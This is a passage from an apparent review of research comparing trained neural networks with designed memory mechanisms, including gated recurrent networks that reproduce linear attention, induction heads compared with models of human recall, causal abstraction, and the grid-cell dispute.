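Zucchet and colleagues studied a simple recurrent network in which each unit multiplies its old value by a fixed factor $\lambda$ and adds something new. The network has one gate before the memory and one after it:

$$h_t = \lambda \odot h_{t-1} + g^{in}(x_t), \qquad y_t = D\, g^{out}(h_t), \qquad g(x) = (W_m x) \odot (W_x x)$$

Each gate multiplies two weighted sums of the same vector, and the matrix $D$ adds up the results. Unlike an LSTM's gates, these have no sigmoid, so the multiplying signal can be negative or greater than 1. They act more as a way to multiply two pieces of content than as valves. Linear attention needs this multiplication because every entry of $S$ is a sum of products of one number from a value and one from a key.

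Six units are enough for two-dimensional vectors. Four have $\lambda = 1$, so they add up everything they receive, like the constant error carousel of the 1997 LSTM. The other two have $\lambda = 0$ and hold only the current query. Suppose Ada has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1), and Ben has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 5). The question has the query (0, 1), which matches Ben's key. For simplicity, the names' queries and the question's value are zero.

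| What the unit receives | $\lambda$ | After Ada | After Ben | At the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1 k_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $v_1 k_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $v_2 k_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v_2 k_2$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $q_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $q_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input gate forms the products in the first four rows. It multiplies the query by a constant 1, which leaves it unchanged. At the question, the output gate multiplies the first and third units by $q_1$ and the second and fourth by $q_2$, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 5. $D$ then adds the first two numbers together and the last two together, so the output is (2, 5), which is Ben's value. The query (1, 0) would have returned Ada's value, (3, 1).

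For vectors of length $d$, this takes $d^2 + d$ units. The network can use fewer because the output depends on the key and query matrices only through their product. If the value matrix is invertible, the network can therefore use the values as keys and change the queries to compensate. $S$ is then symmetric, so one unit can store both $S_{12}$ and $S_{21}$, and the total falls to $d(d+1)/2 + d$. Even so, the number of weights in the construction grows as $d^4$, while attention needs only $3d^2$.

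A single LSTM layer can do approximately the same computation. The input gate has to carry the value, the candidate has to carry the key, and the output gate has to carry the query. The forget gate must stay at 1, and the other signals must stay in the range where the squashing functions are nearly linear. The input and output gates then no longer control what is stored or read out. A GRU can't do this with any number of layers, because using its update gate as one factor in a product also changes how much of the old state the unit keeps.

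### What training finds

Zucchet and colleagues first trained a network of 100 units to reproduce the output of a linear attention layer with random weights and four-dimensional inputs. After training, 86 units could be deleted without changing the network's output. Of the remaining 14, ten had $\lambda = 1$ and four had $\lambda = 0$, the same numbers as in the compact construction. The researchers could reconstruct the sums of key–value products from the ten and the query from the four. They also compared the formulas for the trained network and the attention layer term by term and found them almost identical, so the match extends to inputs unlike those in training.

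Training needed about twice the minimum number of units to find this solution. The architecture also mattered. With six-dimensional inputs, neither the LSTM nor the GRU learned to reproduce the attention layer, and the LSTM did about as badly as the GRU even though it could have represented the solution. A recent linear recurrent design with only an output gate did much better when the researchers added an input gate, and much worse when they replaced its gates with an ordinary feed-forward layer of the same size. Multiplication therefore seems essential, but an architecture that can multiply doesn't always learn to use it to reproduce attention.

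In this experiment, attention was the right answer by design. The second experiment is more interesting because nothing in it refers to attention. The network receives 12 pairs $(x_t, y_t)$ that follow the same linear rule, $y = Wx$, and has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Each sequence has a different $W$, so the network has to work it out from the examples, which is a simple case of *in-context learning*. One approach is to start from a guess of zero for $W$ and take one step of gradient descent on the 12 pairs, which gives the prediction

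$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{12} y_t \,(x_t^\top x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is linear attention, with the $y_t$ as values, the $x_t$ as keys and the new $x$ as the query. For three-dimensional inputs, the best step size is $1/(12 + 3 - 0.2)$, or 0.0676. The corresponding coefficients in the trained network were about 0.068, and all other terms were negligible. Its error was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best single step. Gradient descent had found attention without a teacher.

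Networks can also learn from examples without attention. With enough parameters, LSTMs and GRUs did better on this task than one step of gradient descent, and the GRU, which can't implement linear attention, did best.

In a third task, the network saw eight pairs of symbols and then had to name the partner of one of them. Linear attention can solve this, but the network found a different method that needs fewer resources and works because each symbol appears in only one pair. It reserves one memory unit for each possible answer and stores in it a number representing that answer's partner. If Ada is 1 and is paired with France, and Ben is 2 and is paired with Thailand, the France unit holds 1 and the Thailand unit holds 2. For a question about Ben, the output gate computes $-(1-2)^2 = -1$ for France and $-(2-2)^2 = 0$ for Thailand, and the network chooses Thailand because its value is larger.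 Zucchet and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as similar to linear attention, but their analysis supports this only for a variant in which the current input gates the memory directly.

### Weighting the examples

Plain linear attention gives all the examples in a prompt the same weight, even if some of them follow a different rule. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, worked out what changes when the recurrence has a forget gate. In the simplest case, the gate at each token is a single number $g_i$. The network can then compute

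$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \, y_i \,(x^\top P x_i), \qquad \omega_i = g_{i+1}\, g_{i+2} \cdots g_{n+1}$$

where $P$ is a learned matrix that adjusts the size of the step in each direction. This is again one step of gradient descent, but with a weight $\omega_i$ on each example. With more layers, the network can take more steps.

If a prompt switches to a new rule halfway, a nearly closed gate at the first new example makes all the earlier examples count for very little. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a gated network predicts better than plain linear attention when the examples differ in how closely they relate to the question. If each token has a single gate between 0 and 1, an older example can never count for more than a newer one. Gates with several components can weight each part of the input separately.

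### A model of the hippocampus as attention

The *Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* is a model of the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex. It moves around a grid and predicts its next observation. If its first observation is a cat and it then moves one step north, east, south and west, it should predict the cat again, even on a grid it has never explored. A recurrent part tracks the location $g$ from the movements alone, and a memory stores each observation $x$ with the location where it occurred.

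Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, rewrote the retrieval of an observation from this memory as

$$x^{retrieved}_t = \alpha \sum_{\tau < t} (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. This is linear attention with locations as queries and keys and observations as values. The equality holds for a simplified version of the model. The original repeats its retrieval step until the result settles, and each step includes a nonlinear function. Whittington and colleagues analysed a single step without that function, and assumed that two other weighting factors stay constant.

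They also built a transformer to match the model and trained it on the same task. It used softmax, but its queries and keys depended only on location, and its values depended only on observations. A recurrent network computed the location from the movements, whereas ordinary transformers number the tokens in order. After training, some units in the location vectors resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points. The attention weights behaved somewhat like place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire in a particular place.

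The grid cells are weak evidence about attention because they appeared in the recurrent part, and earlier studies had already found similar units in recurrent networks trained to navigate. Whittington and colleagues attribute the close relationship between the two systems to their mathematics, not to shared learned representations. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary transformers, since its designers built in the separation of location and content.

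### Induction heads and human recall

For pretrained language models, the most detailed comparison with human memory concerns induction heads, which predict "Carla" after "Ben" if the text contained "Ben Carla" before. This usually takes two heads in different layers, and there are two ways to do it:

- In *K-composition*, the first head adds to each token's vector a note of which token came before it. At the second "Ben", the induction head looks for a key that means "preceded by Ben" and finds "Carla".
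- In *Q-composition*, the first head works at the second "Ben". It finds the first "Ben" and copies its position, and the induction head then looks for the token one place further on.

Psychologists study a similar ability with *free recall*, in which people read a list of words and then name them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to continue with a word that was near it in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. The *context maintenance and retrieval model* (CMR) explains this with a context vector that changes slowly as the words go by:

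$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{IN}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$$

The term $t_i^{IN}$ is the current word's contribution, and $\beta$ controls how fast the context drifts. CMR is thus a recurrent network with a fixed forgetting factor $\rho$. It links each word with the context just before it. Recalling a word retrieves a mixture of its own representation and that earlier context, in proportions $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. This mixture becomes part of the cue for the next word.

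For example, if someone has just recalled Carla from the list Ada, Ben, Carla, Dora, Emil, with $\beta = 0.6$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, Dora matches the cue with a strength of 0.76, Ben with 0.64, Emil with 0.61 and Ada with 0.51. These strengths leave out whatever was in the context before Carla was recalled. The restored earlier context strengthens the match equally for neighbours on both sides. Carla's own representation strengthens it only for later words, because it entered the context after Ada and Ben had appeared.

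Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that both of CMR's retrieval steps are linear attention. The first step uses words as keys and contexts as values, and the second reverses these roles. Run in sequence, the steps work like the two heads in Q-composition, with context in place of position.

To see whether trained heads behave like CMR, Li and colleagues gave 12 language models a list of 100 random words twice. At each word in the second copy, they measured a head's attention scores for the same word in the first copy and for the five words on either side of it. They then adjusted CMR's parameters to fit the resulting curve. The remaining error, divided by the variance of the scores, is the *CMR distance*. The average distance was 0.11 for the 20 strongest induction heads and 0.12 for the top 200. Fitting a bell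 curve with the same number of parameters gave distances of about 1. The fitted drift rates were similar to those of people. Heads with low distances were mostly in the middle and late layers.

The fits are good, but the comparison with the bell curve is weaker evidence for CMR than it appears. If the variance is the variance across positions, a flat line at the average score would also have a distance of about 1. A narrow bell centred on the next word should have a much smaller distance, so the procedure for fitting the bell curve may have failed. CMR is also very flexible. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, it recalls the list strictly in order, as an ideal induction head would, and it also fits heads that attend to the repeated word itself. A low CMR distance therefore doesn't establish that a head resembles human memory in particular, and the fitted parameters are better evidence for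 that.

Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest distances made most of the models worse at using earlier text to predict later text than removing random heads did. Li and colleagues point out that the heads might matter for a reason unrelated to CMR. They also leave open whether large transformers contain anything like CMR's drifting context vector, so the evidence from these models is about the shape of the attention curve, not the mechanism behind it.

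Models' predictions resemble human recall less than their attention scores do. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, then repeated a word from the middle of the list. Most versions of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had originally come right after it and, unlike people, hardly favoured the repeated word's other neighbours. Llama showed almost no preference of any kind. Softmax may explain the difference between the scores and the predictions, because it can turn a gentle slope in the scores into a sharp peak.

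Induction heads cause much of that peak. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probability of the next word in the list was about 0.04. It fell to 0.014 when Bajaj and colleagues removed the 100 strongest induction heads and rose to 0.069 when they removed 100 others. In the base version of Gemma, however, removing either group eliminated most of the peak.

Recurrent networks with attention offer a closer match to CMR. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (Salvatore and Zhang, 2025) studies a machine translation design in which one GRU reads the input, another produces the output, and attention gives the second GRU access to the first's earlier states. The GRU's state corresponds to CMR's context, and attention corresponds to the return of an earlier context. When trained on free recall, these networks converged on the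 behaviour that earlier work had derived as optimal for CMR. Partly trained networks behaved more like ordinary people. Networks with a smaller state relied more on attention, which suggests that retrieval can make up for a small working memory.

Salvatore and Zhang argue that engineers who cared only about translation arrived at the same architecture as psychologists who cared only about human data, so the architecture is probably a good one for the job. The LSTM and PBWM support a similar argument for gates. In both cases, people designed the components, and training only determined how the network used them.

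### Does the brain store keys and values?

The matrix in linear attention is updated by the same rule as a classic model of learning in the brain, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose that the hippocampus stores keys, which must be easy to tell apart so that the right memory can be found, and the neocortex stores values, which must preserve the memory's content. In a small simulation, gradient descent produced this difference by itself. The keys of two classes of items moved to opposite corners of the space, while the values moved to the network's target outputs.

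That the formulas agree is not much of an argument, because a great many systems fit this one. Gershman and colleagues cite a proof that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key–value memory, with its training inputs as keys and its past errors as values. The case for the brain has to come from experiments on people and animals, and they review several kinds:

- Forgetting often looks like a failure to find a memory that still exists. In one study, people learned where words appeared on a screen. With time they recalled fewer of the locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before.
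- Rats that had received a shock in one box froze only in that box a day later, but after a week they also froze in another. A brief return to the first box made the fear specific again, though not in rats with damage to the hippocampus.
- When two routes overlap, the hippocampus comes to represent the shared stretch differently for each, as one would expect of keys that have to be distinct.
- People can often tell that they know an answer before they can produce it. A key could match the question without the value becoming available.

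These results fit a memory that separates addresses from content and is limited mainly by interference, but they don't support attention specifically. The older idea that the hippocampus indexes memories in the neocortex predicts many of them too, and none of these experiments measured whether the brain weights memories by how well a query matches a key. Gershman and colleagues themselves call the links speculative.

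The findings concern long-term memory, where keeping old items and selecting among them later may be a good strategy. For working memory, Zucchet and colleagues speculate that circuits in the prefrontal cortex could hold associations in their activity, as their networks do, if neurons there can multiply signals. Whittington and colleagues note that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still speak and understand language, so if the brain uses something like attention for language, it probably does so outside the hippocampus.

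## When do a built and a trained mechanism count as the same?

A trained mechanism can match a built one in different ways, and a claim that training has reproduced a built mechanism means little until we know which kind of match it is. An attention sink has almost the same equation as an output gate. The Brown group's keys have a different equation from an input gate, but they react to patching as an input gate would. Induction heads resemble a model of human recall mainly in the shape of a curve.

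### Five levels of sameness

| Level | What has to match | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The outputs for the same inputs | Accuracy and errors, especially on unusual inputs |
| Algorithm | All the steps, and how each depends on the others | Changing several internal signals, in cases where rival algorithms give different answers |
| Causal variable | One internal quantity, with the same causes and effects | Changing that quantity and checking the output |
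| Representation | The patterns of activity | Recordings of activity and measures of similarity |
| Physical layout | The parts and their connections | The wiring or the equations |

The input gate in the Brown group's transformers matches a PBWM gate at some of these levels. If Carla comes with "Ignore", both networks answer later questions as if she had never appeared, so they behave the same way, at least on sequences like those in the tests. They also share a causal variable, an internal signal that depends on the instruction and determines whether the network can retrieve Carla when answering later questions.

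The algorithms match only in part. PBWM overwrites Ben with Carla, while the transformer keeps both. This difference shows up under patching but not in ordinary answers. The patching experiments don't show whether the patterns of activity are alike. The physical layout is clearly different, since a PBWM gate controls a whole stripe and a transformer key belongs to a single token. Saying that the transformer learned an input gate therefore correctly describes a causal variable but not the layout.

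### Causal abstraction

Comparing algorithms requires a definition of what it means for a network to carry one out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base theirs on *causal abstraction*. They treat both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables that depend on one another, so that a researcher can change one variable and see what follows. The network implements the algorithm if some translation between the two makes the effects of these changes agree:

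$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it.

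In their example, a network receives two pairs and has to say whether the pairs have the same relation. For "Ada Ada, Ben Carla" the answer is no, because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. For "Ada Dora, Ben Carla" the answer is yes, because neither pair matches. One algorithm first checks whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), then whether the second does ($B_2$), and answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

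To test for $B_1$, a researcher runs the network on "Ada Dora, Emil Emil", records the activity that supposedly represents $B_1$, and copies it into a run on "Ada Ada, Ben Carla". If the activity does represent $B_1$, the network now treats both pairs as non-matching and should change its answer to yes. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such exchanges in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Path patching and the exchange of binding IDs work on the same principle.

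In a network built by hand, $B_1$ can have its own neurons. If the two items are numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, one neuron can compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and the two are equal only when the items match. Geiger and a different group of colleagues found no set of neurons that corresponded to $B_1$ or $B_2$ in a network trained on this task. They found both variables after rotating the space of activity in a layer, that is, describing the layer's state along new axes that each combine many neurons. A trained gate can likewise be a direction in a layer, whereas an LSTM has designated gate units.

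### Same fixed points, different geometry

Recurrent networks with and without gates can match at one level and differ at another. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and networks with a single update gate. The networks also varied in size, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the activation function each unit applies to its input, and each configuration was trained from 30 random starts.

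One task was a flip-flop with three channels. A 1 or a −1 occasionally arrived on a channel, and the network had to keep outputting the last value received on each. It therefore had to store one of $2^3 = 8$ combinations. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and states near these moved towards one corner or another.

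To compare these arrangements, the researchers started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where it went, then used the results to graph the transitions between fixed points. They left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were fewer than 10% of the total. The graphs were very similar for all four architectures. Researchers in the 1990s had already described recurrent networks similarly, as machines that move between a limited set of states, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

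The networks' patterns of activity were less alike. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared them using SVCCA, a common measure that finds the linear transformation that makes two networks' activity correlate as strongly as possible. By this measure, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function. The networks had the same corners and the same routes between them, but their activity traced different shapes.

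In another task, the network received two noisy streams of numbers and a cue indicating which one to add up. All the architectures used the same strategy, keeping the total on an approximate line attractor, but the built gates affected how the networks carried it out. The plain networks used a single slow mode, while the gated ones had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several modes.

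These results are good evidence that a task can determine a network's fixed points, the states where its memory stops changing, whether or not the network has gates. They are weaker evidence about gating itself, because the researchers located the fixed points with the changing inputs set to zero, which left nothing for a gate to let in or keep out. Two networks could have the same fixed points and still protect their memories from new inputs in different ways.

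The study also casts doubt on SVCCA as a test of shared mechanisms. In the adding task, trained networks could score as more similar to untrained ones than to trained ones with a different activation function. A high score may therefore reflect the architecture rather than anything the networks learned.

### Many explanations for one network

Li and Webb's small transformers apply the same kind of rule as Llama but with different circuits, so matching behaviour doesn't show that two networks use the same algorithm. Changing internal signals rules out some candidate algorithms, but may not narrow them to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks so small that the possible explanations can be listed and checked one by one.

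Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR by testing that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by testing separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons of each subnetwork could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They then searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm.

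The totals exaggerate the problem for our purposes, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. Someone who claims only that a network learned a certain algorithm can accept several locations for it, but that claim is in doubt if a different algorithm passes the same test.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted subnetworks rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, with no clear further change beyond four functions. The number might therefore be lower in language models, which learn many tasks. Still, in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked on their own.

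The translation $\tau$ can also make two mechanisms appear to match when they don't. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input.

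Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice, even with networks that don't solve the task. A language model should continue "Ada and Ben went to the market. Ben gave a book to" with "Ada". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a flexible, nonlinear translation between this algorithm and several Pythia language models. It reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation.

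A match is less likely to be spurious when the translation is simple. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model did not come close to a perfect match until it was fully trained. However, a linear test can miss a real mechanism. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that no linear translation captures, although Geiger and colleagues know of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

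Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. They keep their broad definition of implementation but say that an explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and faces by working out $B_1$ and $B_2$, she should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. This suggests testing a translation by fitting it on some inputs and checking it on others of a different kind, where one that only memorised its examples should fail.

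Patching can miss a real mechanism as well as suggest a false one, because it tests only the signal the researcher chose. The Brown group's test of keys would have missed a network that blocked ignored items through their values. A patching result is also weak evidence for one algorithm if another predicts the same result. The Brown group could rule out one such alternative, a search by name, only by changing the name in the question as well as the register.

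### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex are the best-known case in which researchers may have found what they were looking for. Each cell fires at locations that form a hexagonal pattern. Neuroscientists link these cells to *path integration*, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. If a network trained only on path integration developed grid cells, this would be striking evidence that the task itself calls for them.

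Two studies from 2018 seemed to show this. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to output their position and found units with grid-like patterns, though the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a network that contained an LSTM. Later work found that such results depended heavily on the settings. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), the grids were square instead of hexagonal when the learning rate was too high, and grids appeared only with certain ways of encoding the output. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that an attempt to reproduce the LSTM result produced grid patterns only with the original batch size of 10 training examples.

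*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) gives the full version of Sorscher, Mel and colleagues' theory of when grids should appear. Their networks output the activity of simulated place cells, and in the theory, whether grids appear depends on the shape of each cell's activity around its location. If the shape is a single bump (a Gaussian curve), the theory predicts no repeating pattern. If the bump has a ring of suppression around it, one spacing dominates, and the requirement that firing rates can't be negative makes the pattern hexagonal.

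A simplified calculation in one dimension shows why the ring matters. Any curve is a sum of waves, and for a bump of width $\sigma_E$ minus a wider one of width $\sigma_I$, with equal areas, the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is

$$\tilde{f}(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

With widths of 1 and 2, the strength is 0 at $k = 0$, 0.47 at $k = 1$ and 0.01 at $k = 3$, so waves with a frequency near 1 stand out. Without the second term, the values are 1, 0.61 and 0.01. The strongest component then has a frequency of zero, so it doesn't repeat.

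Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks, with and without gates, to test how often grids appear. Most networks learned to track a simulated animal's position to within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, but few had anything like grid cells. The search favoured grids because it concentrated on settings that had produced them before and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit scored high enough.

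The target for the output made most of the difference:

| What the network had to output | Result |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or simulated place cells with a plain bump | No grid cells |
| Bump with a ring of suppression, as the earlier papers described it | Grid cells rare at best |
| A special version of this shape, found in the earlier papers' code | Grid cells |
| The same special shape, but with varied widths and several bumps per cell, as in real place cells | No grid cells, though tracking was just as accurate |

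Even the spacing of the grids followed from the width the programmer chose for the target. In a dense search of 1,086 runs with the second kind of target, one run produced excellent grids, but two others that differed only in their random starts did not.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that this fitted their theory, because hexagonal grids appear when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. They added in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained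 networks.

Both sides agree that the shape of the target matters. They disagree about whether grid cells emerge reliably when the target has the right shape, and about whether a result that needs such a target tells us anything about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on the original claim, because thousands of their networks tracked their position well without grid cells, so the task alone doesn't require them.

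The dispute has since narrowed. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the literature and conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells when they must integrate their path, encode their position precisely, and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. They don't consider sensitivity to settings a fatal problem, because the brain might have the right settings. The ring of suppression is a more serious problem, since recorded place cells fit a plain bump better.

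In the reviewers' account, path integration matters, but for a different feature than the early studies suggested. Some models produce hexagons without path integration, but their grids point in two directions, 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration lines them up, as in the brain. A further feature, several groups of grid cells with different spacings, emerged in only two models, one of them by Schaeffer and colleagues. The other is by Dorrell and colleagues, so the reviewers are not neutral on this point. The subject remains open, and *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that joining a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells does not make both emerge together.

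Even when a trained network's grid cells look like the brain's, they may have a different function. In mice, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells made path integration worse. In the standard recurrent networks that develop grcells, *band cells*, which are active in parallel stripes, seem to do the path integration, and the networks can track their position without the grid cells. Comparing firing patterns alone would not reveal this difference.

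A statistical comparison with the brain can miss it too. One group reported that networks with the special target predicted the activity of mouse neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the score mostly reflects how varied a network's activity is, because more varied activity gives the statistical fit more signals to combine. They cite preliminary evidence from a comparison of five architectures, in which the networks with more varied activity scored higher.

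### Controls for a claim of convergence

A claim that training has reproduced a built mechanism should pass these controls:

- The researchers name the level of sameness and say what result would count against it.
- The mechanism appears from many random starts and under a range of reasonable settings, and the failures are part of the published result.
- Neither the architecture nor the training target already contains the mechanism.
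- The same analysis finds nothing in untrained networks, or in networks trained on a task that doesn't need the mechanism.
- At least one test uses a case in which a rival algorithm predicts a different answer.
- The translation between network and algorithm is simple, and it still works on kinds of input that played no part in finding it.
- Disabling the mechanism damages the behaviour that it is supposed to explain.

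## What a match would tell us about language models

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, face hundreds or thousands of unlabeled attention heads. A match with a designed mechanism could give them something specific to look for and change how they interpret a head's attention weights. How much it helps depends on whether findings carry over between architectures and from small models to large ones.

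### Designed memories as hypotheses

PBWM has separate gates for storing and reading, which gave the Brown group a reason to patch keys and queries separately. Someone who wasn't looking for separate gates could have examined the same attention weights and seen only heads that attend to the right token.

Research on human memory has been useful in the same way for *hybrid* models, which combine attention layers with recurrent ones such as Mamba. A hybrid stores what it has read in a cache of keys and values for every token and in a recurrent state of fixed size. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two hybrids read a text, deleted either the cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items in small dictionaries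 and lists. With only the recurrent state, they got none right. But the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of their ability to follow instructions such as to answer in French, while the cache alone preserved about 1%, although a model with only the cache could still name the language it had been told to use.

Deleting a record puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first text in the language requested in the second.

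They then borrowed two tests that psychologists use to produce false memories in people. After a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often reported that the list had contained "sleep". After "sunflower" and "moonlight", the models often reported "sunlight", but they rarely did so when only one half of "sunlight" had appeared. The recurrent state seems to preserve meanings and parts of words but lose track of which parts belonged together. An accuracy score would not have revealed this, and they needed a theory of how memories go wrong to come up with the test.

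Such theories can also mislead. Afendulev and colleagues found that the records in attention and in the recurrent state differed in what the model could do with them, not in how long they lasted. They point out that a natural first guess would be to treat attention as long-term memory and the recurrent state as a short-term buffer, which doesn't fit these results.

Recurrent layers also help select what attention retrieves, a job left out when they are described as a compressed memory. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 is the attention layer that first retrieves the answer. The three recurrent layers just before it, which Zeng and colleagues call the Address block, determine which entry it retrieves. When they copied this block's output at the last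 token from a prompt about "banana" into a prompt about "ginger", the model answered with the value for "banana" in 99% of cases. The block mainly affects the query. Layer 19 favoured the right entry in every prompt when its keys were computed without the block, but in only about half of the prompts when its query was. In the terms used for the Brown group's transformers, the recurrent layers set the output gate and the attention layer reads through it.

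This is compatible with the complete failure of the recurrent state in the deletion experiment. Afendulev and colleagues deleted a record before the question arrived. The recurrent layers could still process the question and build a query, but with the cache gone, the query had nothing to retrieve.

Whether transformers are good models of the brain matters less here than one might expect. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that they are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and that neuroscientists have neglected them. Some object that much of the architecture looks biologically implausible. Neuroskeptic replies that several groups have proposed ways to build something like it from brain cells. Another objection is that the inventors of transformers wanted to translate text, not model the brain. Neuroskeptic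 replies that they may have stumbled on a solution similar to the brain's because they were trying to reproduce something that brains do. Neuroskeptic leaves open whether the brain uses such a mechanism.

Whether a network's mechanisms match the brain's matters little for interpreting the network. The "sleep" test would have exposed the same error in the recurrent state even if human false memories had a different cause. The analogy does harm when someone uses it instead of a test. For example, the Brown group's network had an input gate but kept outdated values, so it would be wrong to assume that any model with such a gate also erases them.

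### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shows how much each token attends to each earlier one, but sinks make it a misleading guide to which tokens are relevant. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a first token with a value near zero, 4% to "Thailand" and 1% to everything else. The first token looks the most important on the map, but four fifths of the head's small output comes from "Thailand".

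Fu and colleagues turned this into a measure of how important a head is, by averaging its gate value over all the tokens in a batch of texts:

$$\text{Imp} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} G_t$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens and $G_t$ is the head's gate value at token $t$, whether implicit or built. They applied the measure to Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary attention), gpt-oss-20b (a sink parameter) and Qwen3-Next (an explicit gate). In all three, some heads had consistently high values while many others were nearly closed. Fu and colleagues call this *head collapse*. In models that they trained themselves, it grew worse during training, and largely the same heads stayed active on different datasets.

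If the closed heads do nothing, removing them should be harmless. Fu and colleagues write that earlier work preserved accuracy while zeroing more than 25% of heads, but the two studies they cite support a weaker claim. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) could zero an average of about 12% of heads across 14 models while keeping accuracy on the MMLU test within 1% of the original. They chose which heads to zero separately for each input, so a head that was inactive on one question may have been active on the next.

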